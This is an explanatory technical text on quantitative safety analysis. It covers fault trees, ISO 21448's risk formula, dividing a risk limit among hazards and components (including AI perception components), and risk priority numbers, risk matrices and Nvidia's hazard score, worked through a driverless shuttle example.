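A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from the event the engineers want to avoid, called the top event, back to its causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must all be present. In the shuttle's tree, the top event is serious harm, and an OR gate below it joins the four hazards. Below the pedestrian hazard, an AND gate joins the two misses.

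Engineers first used fault trees in 1961, on a missile launch control system. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, an early calculation for the Apollo programme produced such a low probability of bringing astronauts home safely that NASA stopped calculating such figures until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted the method after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

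A cut set is a set of failures that together suffice for the top event. It is minimal if every failure in it is needed. For the top event "the shuttle does not brake for a pedestrian", the two misses form a minimal cut set. If the brakes had a single controller, its failure alone would be another. The controller's failure together with a camera miss would be a cut set but not a minimal one, since the camera miss is not needed.

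Jahanian works through an industrial safety system with two paths for detecting a dangerous condition and two valves for containing it. One path consists of two sensors and a logic unit, all of which must work, and the other consists of a sensor and a relay. The system fails only if both paths fail or both valves fail.

To find the minimal cut sets, Jahanian starts a table with the top event and replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go in the same row, and each input of an OR gate gets its own row. When no gates are left, each row is a cut set, and the analyst deletes any that are not minimal. In the example, there are three ways to lose one path and two ways to lose the other, which gives six pairs, and the two valves are a seventh pair.

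The probability of a cut set is the product of its members' probabilities if they are independent. Adding the probabilities of all minimal cut sets gives the probability of the top event. In Jahanian's example, each valve fails at a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but staff discover a failure only at the yearly test. A failed valve therefore goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so each valve is out of action about 0.66% of the time. The probability that both valves are out at once is 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 95% of the total of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for all seven cut sets.

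A limit per hour must be compared with a rate, not a probability. The valve pair fails when one valve breaks while the other is already out of action. This happens at a rate of 2 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.0066, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The product must contain exactly one rate, because multiplying the two valves' failure rates would give a number in units of "per hour squared", which can't be compared with the limit.

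Software does this work for large trees, but Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that it will not detect when the same failure has been entered under two names. Suppose the shuttle's two detectors share a power supply that is down in 1 of 10,000 encounters. If the tree lists this failure once as "camera power fails" and once as "lidar power fails", the program treats the two entries as independent and calculates the probability that both detectors lose power as 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁴.

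Some fault trees have more than a million minimal cut sets, so programs skip those with a probability below a cutoff such as 10⁻¹². A million skipped sets just below the cutoff could add up to 10⁻⁶, which is the shuttle's entire limit. Analysts should check the program's estimate of the total probability it left out, and lower the cutoff if that total is too large.

### The worked example in ISO 21448

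ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known by its number, ISO 21448, covers hazards in vehicles that have no fault in the usual sense but whose specification or performance is inadequate. A sensor that cannot see ice on a truck's roof is one example. An annex, C.2, shows how to turn an acceptable rate of harm into an acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour, such as needless braking. Putze and colleagues examine its formula, which in their notation is:

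A_H = R_HB × P(E | HB) × P(C | E) × P(S | C)

The rate of the hazardous behaviour (R_HB) is acceptable if it is no higher than the acceptable rate of harm (A_H) divided by the product of three probabilities. These are the probabilities that the vehicle is in a situation where the behaviour can do harm (E), that nobody can then avert the harm (C), and that the harm is severe enough to count (S).

Putze and colleagues object that the formula leaves out conditions. The probability of severe harm should depend on everything that came before it, so P(S | C) should be P(S | C, E, HB). Suppose 1% of all rear-end collisions cause severe injury, because most happen in slow queues, but the share is 5% when a car brakes needlessly at motorway speed. A manufacturer that used the 1% figure would accept five times as many needless brakings as it should.

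The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. For the shuttle's needless braking, with A_H at 10⁻⁶ and harm in 2 cases out of 10,000, the formula would allow 5 × 10⁻³ needless brakings per hour. Needless braking alone would then reach the overall limit, and the other three hazards would raise the total to 1.55 × 10⁻⁶.

They also object that the annex takes all three probabilities as known from field data, although at least exposure depends partly on the system. A manufacturer that borrows such figures has to justify doing so.

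The annex is informative, which means that manufacturers do not have to follow it, and a worked example may simplify. But Putze and colleagues think that these faults go beyond simplification, and the shuttle's numbers support them on the missing sum. They propose this inequality instead:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

Here T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour, E a hazardous event and H the harm. The sum runs over every combination of T, B and E that the engineers have identified as possibly leading to H. This is the same upper bound for overlapping events, with each hazard's chain of conditional probabilities written out. If there is only one combination, the right-hand side is a single product much like the one in the annex.

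The example of the truck with ice on its roof shows why the sum is necessary. In one route to harm, the car fails to detect the ice and keeps its usual distance from the truck. In another, the car sees a plate of ice falling and swerves, but its collision-avoidance system cuts the manoeuvre short to avoid hitting a vehicle in the next lane, and the plate hits the car. Both routes end in the same harm, so counting only one would underestimate its probability. The swerve can also cause other harm, for example if the car rolls over.

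If the upper bound is too high to be useful, a manufacturer can subtract the overlaps, but Putze and colleagues point out that it would then have to validate the probabilities of those overlaps too.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) adopt the critique in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* and keep the annex's simple form only for chains in which each step depends solely on the previous one. But their own general model sets a criterion for each hazardous behaviour and assesses each one separately, so a manufacturer using it would still have to add up the results to check an overall limit.

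Work on a second edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The new edition entered the working-draft stage, an early step in ISO's procedure, on 3 July 2026. The 2022 edition, including Annex C.2, remains in force.

### Injuries and deaths in one total

The shuttle's total combines serious injuries and deaths. Suppose that the engineers separate them:

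| Hazard | Serious injuries per hour | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle does not brake for a pedestrian | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The shuttle enters too small a gap | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The shuttle brakes hard for no reason | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A door closes on a passenger | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| Total | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The shuttle's combined total of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ still meets its limit of 10⁻⁶ for both kinds of harm together. But the shuttle would exceed the European Commission's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, and a reader could not tell this from the total alone.

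Putze and colleagues keep the severities separate by multiplying each product by the probability that the harm has a given severity. This gives a sum for each severity class, which a manufacturer can compare with a separate limit. However, separate sums may not show which of two designs is better. A shuttle that brakes more often than the original might cause fewer deaths, only 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, but more serious injuries, 1.42 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, because of the braking. It would pass the test on deaths, which the original fails, but exceed the combined limit, which the original meets.

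An expected-harm calculation combines hazards into a single number by giving each severity a weight. If a death counts as much as ten serious injuries, both designs score exactly 1.92 × 10⁻⁶ injury equivalents per hour. The original shuttle is better if the weight is five, and the timid one is better if it is twenty. The choice of design therefore depends on a value judgement that isn't visible in the final number.

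Separate sums are better for checking a limit, because a reader can see how many deaths the manufacturer expects. Weights are more useful for comparing designs that already meet every limit, provided the manufacturer publishes the weights.

### Uncertain inputs

The inputs to the total are estimates, and multiplying them compounds their errors. The pedestrian hazard's rate is the product of four numbers, so if each were twice as high as estimated, the rate would be sixteen times as high, or 8 × 10⁻⁷. The shuttle's total would then be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which exceeds the limit.

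Stamatelatos and colleagues describe the uncertainty of a failure rate with a median and an error factor. The true rate has a 5% chance of being above the median multiplied by the error factor, and a 5% chance of being below the median divided by it. They usually assume a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. In their Space Shuttle data, the external leakage rate of one burst disk (a safety part that ruptures under excess pressure) has a median of 6.58 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and an error factor of 15, so the upper value is 225 times the lower one. The database recorded no failures of this part.

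Such a distribution has a long tail of high values, so its mean is above its median. For the burst disk, the mean is 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, almost four times the median. An engineer adding up the hazards should use means, because the mean of a total is the sum of the means. A sum of medians would usually be too low.

Suppose that the harm rates of the shuttle's four hazards are medians, each with an error factor of 3. The mean total is then about 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷. To estimate the range of possible totals, engineers use a computer to draw a random value for each hazard, add the four values, and repeat this many thousands of times. If the errors are independent, the true total has about a one in three chance of exceeding the limit and a 5% chance of exceeding about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶.

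Errors in the same direction widen the range. If all four estimates came from one simulator that underestimated every injury by the same factor, the total itself would have an error factor of 3. The value with a 5% chance of being exceeded would then rise to 2.25 × 10⁻⁶.

Each estimate from tests has a confidence level, and combining estimates lowers the confidence that can be guaranteed. Betschinske and colleagues report the rule that ISO 21448 uses for a product of two estimates. If the estimates have chances α₁ and α₂ of being wrong, their product has a confidence of at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). This rule applies the upper bound for overlapping events to errors. Two estimates at 95% confidence guarantee only 90% for their product. By the same reasoning, upper bounds at 95% for each of the shuttle's four hazards would guarantee only 80% for the total, and guaranteeing 95% for the total would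 require 98.75% for each.

Betschinske and colleagues note that the formula in Annex C.2 leaves out the confidence of its terms. They think this may be acceptable for setting a target, particularly as many accident statistics come without confidence bounds, but that including confidence would strengthen the argument. The omission is harder to defend when the aim is to show that a system meets a limit, since a total of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ with an error factor of 3 is much weaker evidence than the same total with an error factor of 1.1.

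### Hazards missing from the list

The sum is an upper bound only for the hazards on the list. Putze and colleagues state that their inequality assumes harm occurs only through combinations that the engineers have identified. If the engineers had overlooked a hazard from the shuttle's wheelchair ramp that caused serious injuries at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the true total would be 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The shuttle would then exceed its limit even though every number in the calculation was correct.

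To keep fault trees manageable, Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest leaving out wiring faults and conditions outside the design, unless there is a particular reason to include them. They also leave out human errors of commission, in which someone does something unforeseen, such as a shuttle attendant wedging a door open during the journey. To include these errors, a model would have to consider an almost unlimited range of actions.

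ISO 21448 does not apply to the hardware and software faults that ISO 26262 covers, and its new edition also excludes cyberattacks and eye damage from lidar beams. A developer who added up only the hazards within the new edition's scope would therefore leave out harm that counts toward the overall limit.

A very low total is a warning sign. Stamatelatos and colleagues call probabilities of 10⁻⁹ or lower "fictitious" and think they generally show that the analysts have missed more likely causes. They recommend going through databases of past failures and checking whether each one is in the tree. For the shuttle, the engineers could look through injury records from ordinary buses. If people had been hurt on ramps, the engineers would find the missing hazard before the shuttle carried anyone.

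This check works poorly for hazards that are new to driverless vehicles, because earlier records don't include them. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is also acceptable. Betschinske and colleagues list exploratory driving on real roads and long fleet tests among the methods the standard recommends. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after release, so they can compare the harm that occurs with the residual risk they estimated.

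## Dividing the limit among hazards and components

Adding up the risks from each hazard shows whether a finished shuttle meets its limit. While still designing the shuttle, engineers need to work in reverse, starting from the overall limit, dividing it among the hazards, and calculating how often each component may fail. That allowed failure rate is the component's target. The team building the camera detector can work to its target before the planner and the doors exist.

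### The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The best-known division of this kind comes from civil aviation. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the safety of airliner systems, traces the figure to the British aviation authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that hazards from the aircraft's own systems caused 10% of them. It concluded that such hazards should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours:

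10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

This limit covered all catastrophic failure conditions together. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The authority found it onerous and somewhat impractical to analyse every hazard in order to show that the sum stayed below 10⁻⁷. It therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share:

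10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The number 100 was an assumption. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at 10⁻⁹, the total would be 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times the original limit. The total could still be within the limit if most of the 300 were far below their targets, but a manufacturer that checks each condition separately would not know whether it is. The FAA can also count a calculated value of up to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, and a hundred conditions at that value would also total 3 × 10⁻⁷.

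The FAA has kept its figures because experience in service has shown the resulting level of safety to be acceptable, and it does not present them as accident-rate goals. That experience comes from using the figures together with other rules. For example, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The safety record of airliners therefore supports the combination of figures and rules, and gives much less reason to apply the number alone to another kind of machine.

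Vincent (2021), in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, derives the same 10⁻⁹ from a different starting point. He puts the accident rate in the 1970s at four per million hours, a tenth of which is 4 × 10⁻⁷. On his account, the limit of 10⁻⁷ deliberately required aircraft systems to be four times as safe as existing ones, whereas on the FAA's account it only held them to the existing level. Vincent also reports that European regulators planned to apply 10⁻⁹ to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas. Such aircraft may not have about 100 catastrophic conditions. He notes that no systematic process checks the assumptions of a safety assessment over an aircraft's life, and he wants regulators and manufacturers to use operating data to do so.

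The FAA also sets limits within a single condition, for catastrophes that need two failures, one of which can stay hidden for more than one flight. These limits stop an aircraft from depending almost entirely on one part. The hidden failures that could combine with a given second failure may have a total probability of at most 1 in 1,000. Once a hidden failure has occurred, the failures that would complete the catastrophe may occur at a rate of at most about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. A pair of failures at both limits would cause a catastrophe at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, ten times the 10⁻⁹ allowed, so the manufacturer still has to add up the rates for all the combinations and check the total against that limit.

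### Equal shares and shares by cost

If the shuttle's engineers split their limit of 10⁻⁶ equally, each of the four hazards may cause 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ serious injuries or deaths per hour. The planner causes 4 × 10⁻⁷ by entering gaps that are too small, so it exceeds its share by 60%. The shuttle as a whole still meets the limit, at 7.5 × 10⁻⁷, because the other three hazards together use less than half of their shares.

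The shuttle can therefore meet the limit without meeting every target. An engineer who knows only that the planner missed its target can't tell whether the shuttle is too dangerous or the planner's share was too small. Improving the planner may still make sense, since it causes more harm than anything else on the shuttle, but the overall limit does not require it.

Engineers can set equal shares before they know anything about the hazards. Once they have estimates, they could instead make each share proportional to the harm that the hazard causes now. The planner would get 5.3 × 10⁻⁷, and every hazard's share would be a third above its estimate. But this rewards bad design, because a more dangerous planner would have received a larger share.

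Dividing the limit according to cost avoids this problem. Suppose the planner and the doors share a limit of 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and halving either one's target doubles the cost of meeting it. If t is the target in units of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the planner costs €4 million ÷ t and the doors cost €1 million ÷ t. With equal targets of 3, the planner costs €1.33 million and the doors €0.33 million, or €1.67 million together. With targets of 4 for the planner and 2 for the doors, they cost €1 million and €0.5 million, which saves 10% for the same total risk.

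No split is cheaper than 4 and 2. Tightening either target slightly from there would cost the same, so the engineers would save nothing by moving a little allowance from one to the other. When costs follow this pattern, each hazard's best share is proportional to the square root of its cost factor, so a hazard that is four times as expensive to reduce gets twice the allowance.

Engineers rarely know these cost curves in advance. The cheapest split may also leave the most risk with the people who are most expensive to protect, so a developer should set any separate limit for pedestrians before using cost to divide the rest of the overall limit.

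### Iterative risk allocation

Researchers in robot motion planning have automated the search for a good split. In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ono and Williams (2008) consider a vehicle that random disturbances can push off its planned path. The operator sets a limit, Δ, on the probability that the vehicle violates any constraint, such as hitting a wall, between start and goal. A plan with many time steps and several constraints at each step can have hundreds of constraints. Ono and Williams give each constraint an allowance, which is the highest probability of violating it that the plan may accept, and require the allowances to add up to no more than Δ. The probability of violating any constraint is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so the whole journey meets the limit. The smaller the allowance for hitting a wall, the further the planned path must stay from that wall.

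*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) uses the example of a racing car to show why it matters how the risk limit is divided. The car has to finish as fast as possible with a crash probability below 0.1%. Driving close to the wall saves time at a bend but not on a straight, so any of the 0.1% assigned to the straights is wasted.

The algorithm moves this unused allowance in repeated rounds:

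1. Give every constraint an equal share of Δ.
2. Find the best path that respects all the shares.
3. Identify the active constraints, where the path runs right up to the safety margin that the share requires. The rest are inactive.
4. Stop if all the constraints are active or all are inactive.
5. Lower the share of each inactive constraint to α × old share + (1 − α) × actual probability of violating it, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
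6. Give the freed allowance to the active constraints and return to step 2.

The version of the algorithm in *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) divides the freed allowance equally among the active constraints. Suppose a racetrack has eight straights and two bends, each with a share of 0.01%. The car's actual crash probability is 0.001% on each straight and the full 0.01% at each bend. With α = 0.5, the share of each straight falls to 0.0055%. This frees 0.036% in total, which raises the share of each bend to 0.028%. The car can now cut the bends more closely, and the shares still add up to 0.1%.

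No round can make the plan worse, because the old path remains allowed after the inactive constraints lose their spare allowance, and a larger allowance for the active ones only adds paths to choose from. However, Ono and Williams point out that a split in which every constraint is active isn't always the best, so the algorithm can stop too early.

The gain over equal shares can be large. In an example with a 3% limit in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), equal shares left the true probability of failure far below the limit, and iterative allocation brought it very close to 3%. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) describes equal shares as simple but generally conservative. "Conservative" here means that the robot was safer than required, and the algorithm trades that extra safety for a better path. A shuttle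 developer with a legal duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable may not be free to make that trade.

The original algorithm also could not start from an equal split of the shuttle's limit, because the planner would exceed its share. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) explains that the algorithm needs an initial plan that satisfies every individual constraint. The paper's alternative moves allowance from inactive constraints to violated ones. On the shuttle, the planner exceeds its share by 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the other hazards leave 4 × 10⁻⁷ unused.

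The engineers should not move all of the unused allowance. Ono and Williams can calculate the probability of violating each constraint because they assume disturbances follow a bell curve. The shuttle's engineers have only estimates, so an allowance that looks unused may in fact be needed. It makes sense to leave a wide margin on the pedestrian hazard, because its estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ assumes the two detectors miss people independently.

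### From hazard shares to component targets

One possible revised division leaves the pedestrian hazard with four times its estimated rate:

| Hazard | Estimated rate per hour | Equal share | Revised share | Component target under the revised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle does not brake for a pedestrian | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Each detector misses at most 2 pedestrians in 1,000 |
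| The shuttle enters too small a gap | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | The planner causes harm at most 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour |
| The shuttle brakes hard for no reason | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | The camera detector causes at most 1.1 × 10⁻³ needless brakings an hour |
| A door closes on a passenger | 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | The door controller causes harm at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour |
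| Total | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | |

To get from a share to a component target, the engineers solve the hazard's formula for the failure probability. For the pedestrian hazard, let m be the miss probability of each detector. If the misses are independent:

0.1 × m² × 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁷, so m = 2 × 10⁻³

The camera detector also has a target for needless braking, and it has to meet both targets at the same sensitivity setting.

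The two detectors don't need equal targets either. If the camera detector missed 4 pedestrians in 1,000 and the lidar detector only 1, the product of their miss rates would be the same and the hazard would stay within its share, even though the camera detector failed to meet its target. A developer with separate suppliers may still prefer fixed targets, because each supplier can then work without knowing how well the other is doing.

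### Targets for AI components

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) describes the general method for setting a learned component's target. The developer starts with the target for a whole safety function, such as stopping at stop signs, and uses a fault tree to derive the component's share. In the paper's example, the component that recognises stop signs may overlook a sign without giving a warning in at most 2 of 1,000 cases. Showing this with 99.99% confidence requires that the component miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 representative test images.

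Kläs and colleagues then divide the component's target between inputs from outside the conditions its developers tested and all other inputs. Untested conditions can arise when a car crosses from Germany into France, or when Germany redesigns its signs. They assume that the component always fails in these conditions. If 0.05% of inputs come from them, those failures use up a quarter of the target and leave about 1.5 failures per 1,000 for everything else. The method follows from probability theory, but the example's numbers are illustrative.

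#### Perception errors on motorways

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, derive a target for a driverless car's whole perception system. (MTBF stands for mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision.) They put severe accidents by human drivers at one per 10⁵ hours and want a driverless car to do at least ten times better, with no more than one collision in 10⁶ hours. They distinguish errors that make a situation look safer than it is, such as a missed car, from errors that make it look more dangerous, such as a false alarm. For each type they multiply two numbers, and they add the results:

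collision rate = Σ (rate of perception errors × probability of a situation in which such an error causes a collision)

The formula assumes that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than in others. Oboril and colleagues used recordings of real traffic on German motorways to estimate how often dangerous situations arise. They found that the perception error rate has to be below 10⁻⁵ to limit collisions to one in 10⁶ hours. If that error rate is per hour, about one error in ten would lead to a collision.

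This calculation allocates the entire limit to missed objects. Oboril and colleagues leave out planning errors because they assume that a formal set of driving rules prevents them. They also neglect false alarms. In their motorway data, a false alarm has to last more than a second to have noticeable consequences, and at 130 km/h a one-second false alarm causes a severe collision only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away.

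Neither omission would suit the shuttle, because its planner causes more than half of the estimated harm and hard braking can injure standing passengers even on an empty road. The traffic recordings are good evidence for the situations they cover, but the 10⁻⁵ figure applies only to cars that follow a lane at 80 to 180 km/h.

#### BMW's safety integrity framework

ISO 21448 suggests breaking down a limit for the vehicle into performance requirements for components, but Werling and colleagues criticise it for being vague about how to do this. They add that ISO/PAS 8800, the industry's guidance on AI in road vehicles, assumes the breakdown already exists. In their own framework, engineers design a system with redundant components, measure how often each component fails, and repeat simulation and sensitivity analysis until the vehicle's risk is acceptable.

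Redundancy makes the component targets much easier to check. In one of their examples, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect the person. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Werling and colleagues allow for the small sample by estimating the miss probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same person is:

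p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a miss to reach the same estimate by testing only the combined system. With a target of 10⁻⁵ for the combined system, each of three equally good sensors could miss about 1.8 pedestrians in 1,000.

This framework has the strongest practical record of the methods for AI components described here, since BMW used it to develop a system that regulators approved. However, the published examples use illustrative numbers, so they do not show how BMW divided its limit.

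#### Budgets for data, hardware and models

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose risk budgets for AI systems of any kind, including language models. They define risk as expected harm and divide it among a system's datasets (D), hardware (H) and models (M):

R ≈ R(D) + R(H) + R(M)

Each part has a budget, and the three budgets add up to the total. Nobody can observe the three risks directly, so a monitoring program infers risk ratings from the system's inputs and outputs. If a part's rating is too high, the program restricts that part, for example by cutting off an unreliable source of documents. Banerjee and Raju require a correction whenever a part exceeds its budget, even if the total is acceptable. By such a rule, the shuttle's planner would have needed a correction under the equal split.

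Banerjee and Raju state that their division is a working tool and that they don't claim the three parts are causally independent. This weakens the budgets considerably. Suppose a medical assistant gives harmful advice because it repeats an outdated drug guide without checking it. Either a newer guide or a model that checked its sources would have prevented the harm. One could assign the harm to the data, to the model or partly to each, so whether each part meets its budget depends on the accounting method.

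The evidence for CENTRY consists of theorems and one worked example. The theorems hold only under assumptions that a developer would have to check for each system, such as the assumption that restricting a part lowers its risk. In the example, an assistant for clinicians confidently answers that a combination of two medicines needs no special review. The monitoring program rates the dataset risk at 0.977, above the threshold of 0.3, and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give another confident answer. It predicts that the rating will then fall to about 0.02. Banerjee and Raju chose these numbers to illustrate the method, so the example does not show that the program would find the right cause in a real system.

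### The argument from component targets to the overall limit

Developers who set component targets rely on the claim that a system whose components all meet their targets is within its limit. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The developer has listed all the hazards.
2. The component figures combine in the way that the developer's model assumes.
3. The model accounts for any dependence between failures.
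4. Harm comes only through the failure of a component.
5. The failure figures from testing hold in operation.

Therefore, if every component meets its target, the system meets its limit.

For the shuttle, let m₁ and m₂ be the miss probabilities of the camera and lidar detectors, a the rate of needless braking per hour, and p and d the harm rates of the planner and the doors. With independent misses, the system-level figure is:

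F = 0.1 × m₁ × m₂ × 0.5 + 2 × 10⁻⁴ × a + p + d

If every component exactly meets its target under the revised division, F equals 10⁻⁶. Lowering any of the five inputs can only lower F, so F is 10⁻⁶ or less for any shuttle whose components all meet or beat their targets. This step is arithmetic, and its application to the real shuttle depends on the premises.

The first premise ensures that F has a term for every hazard, including any from the wheelchair ramp, and the second ensures that each term has the right form. For example, the formula multiplies m₁ by m₂ because the shuttle brakes if either detector reports a pedestrian. If it braked only when both reported one, a miss by either would be enough to cause the hazard. With both detectors at their targets, the pedestrian hazard alone would then cause harm at about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 200 times the overall limit.

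The third premise does not require failures to be independent. If the lidar detector tends to miss the same people as the camera detector, the engineers can replace m₂ with the lidar's miss probability for people whom the camera has missed, and set a target for that probability. The fourth premise is necessary because component targets limit failures but not harm from components that work as specified. The fifth premise allows the engineers to use a miss rate from test drives as the miss rate in service.

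If any premise is false, the shuttle may still be within its limit, but the engineers cannot conclude this from the component results alone.

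## Ranking components to decide what to fix first

Component targets show which parts fall short, but not which to fix first. Engineers usually decide this by scoring each failure or hazard and starting with the worst. Most scores come from judgement, so a team can use them before it has measured any failure rates. Importance measures require a formula for the system's overall probability of harm, but they show how much that probability depends on each component.

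### Risk priority numbers

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways in which each component can fail, called its failure modes, and work out what each would do to the system. They then rate every failure mode from 1 to 10 on three scales: how severe its effect is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect in time. The product of the ratings is the risk priority number (RPN):

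RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The RPN ranges from 1 to 1,000, and the team starts with the highest. For a camera detector that misses a pedestrian, the shuttle's engineers might choose ratings of 10, 2 and 4, which give an RPN of 80. A door motor that often jerks but never hurts anyone might get 3, 8 and 4, which give 96, so the team would fix the door motor first.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, traces such results to the ratings. The severity scale ranks annoyances, loss of secondary functions, loss of primary functions and loss of safety in a single series. Ranks show which of two effects is worse but not by how much, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. If each step on the occurrence scale meant a tenfold increase in frequency, going from 2 to 4 would only double the RPN, although the failure would be 100 times as frequent.

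The order can even depend on whether high or low numbers mean greater risk. A review of 30 papers that promote risk matrices, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), found that practitioners have no standard for this. For example, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 is worst, a risk rated 4 for probability and 2 for severity has a product of 8, and a risk rated 3 for both has a product of 9, so the second risk comes first. If 1 is worst instead, the first risk's ratings become 2 and 4, and the second's stay at 3. The products are still 8 and 9, but the lower product is now more urgent, so the first risk comes first.

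Krisper also doubts that being able to detect a hazard makes it less serious. Whether it does depends on what happens after detection. If a self-check finds a faulty lidar and stops the shuttle, fewer pedestrians get hurt, so a lower RPN is justified. If the self-check only logs the fault and nobody reads the log, the risk stays the same, but the engineers might still lower the RPN just as much. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the RPN in their joint FMEA handbook with a table that gives severity the most weight.

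Khlaaf objects that FMEA, when applied to AI, looks for defects in single components and so misses failures that emerge only in the whole system. She would use it only within a broader framework, and she bases hers on MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard.

### Risk matrices and the hazard risk index

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Engineers place each hazard in a cell, which determines its priority. In the matrix that Khlaaf takes from MIL-STD-882E, severity runs from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible) and frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The number and letter together form the hazard risk index, with 1A the worst and 4E the mildest.

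The codes alone don't put all hazards in order. A hazard in cell 1D is more severe than one in 3B but also rarer, so someone has to decide how the cells compare. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Safety Risk Matrices* reproduces an example from a British defence standard that sorts the cells into four classes. The second-highest class includes remote catastrophic accidents, occasional critical ones, probable marginal ones and frequent negligible ones.

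Khlaaf wrote her framework in 2023 and posted it on arXiv in 2026. An assessor takes one application of an AI system and examines five aspects of its operational design domain: the application itself, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as race or age, and the assets at stake. The assessor gives each hazard an index, proposes mitigations, and recalculates the index once they are in place. This repeats until no undesirable risk is left.

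In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer classifier is trained on data that represent some groups poorly, so it may mistake cancers on non-white skin for something benign. She gives this hazard an index of 2B, meaning critical and probable. Her severity categories are broader than the military ones. Category 2, for example, includes manipulation and discrimination that may lead to mental or physical harm.

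The framework draws attention to people and to uses that an FMEA of the classifier would probably miss. Its weak point is the likelihood rating, which is the letter in a score such as 2B. Khlaaf leaves the estimation of likelihoods outside the scope of her paper and regards the failure probabilities of AI systems as an open problem. One assessor could rate the classifier 2B and another 2D, and the framework provides no way to determine which is right.

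### Nvidia's score from 1 to 64

The chip maker Nvidia gives each hazard a number instead of a cell. Its framework is one of twelve that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out Nvidia's formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

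Frequency gets 1 to 4 points, and each of the other four attributes gets 0.5, 1 or 2. Scores therefore range from 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Hazards score highest when they are frequent, permanent, sudden, random and hard to detect. Simkin and colleagues consider the exact size of a risk less informative than how it compares with other risks, and they designed the score for comparing different kinds of risk across models.

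In one example, hostile prompts cause a model to spread disinformation, a hazard that initially scores 49 points. Engineers block toxic prompts to reduce its frequency, limit the rate of requests to slow its onset, and add a hidden watermark to make the output easier to detect. These controls lower the score to 5. However, the published scale cannot produce a score of 49, because the possible scores jump from 48 to 64. The example is therefore useful mainly as a template for recording which control affects which attribute.

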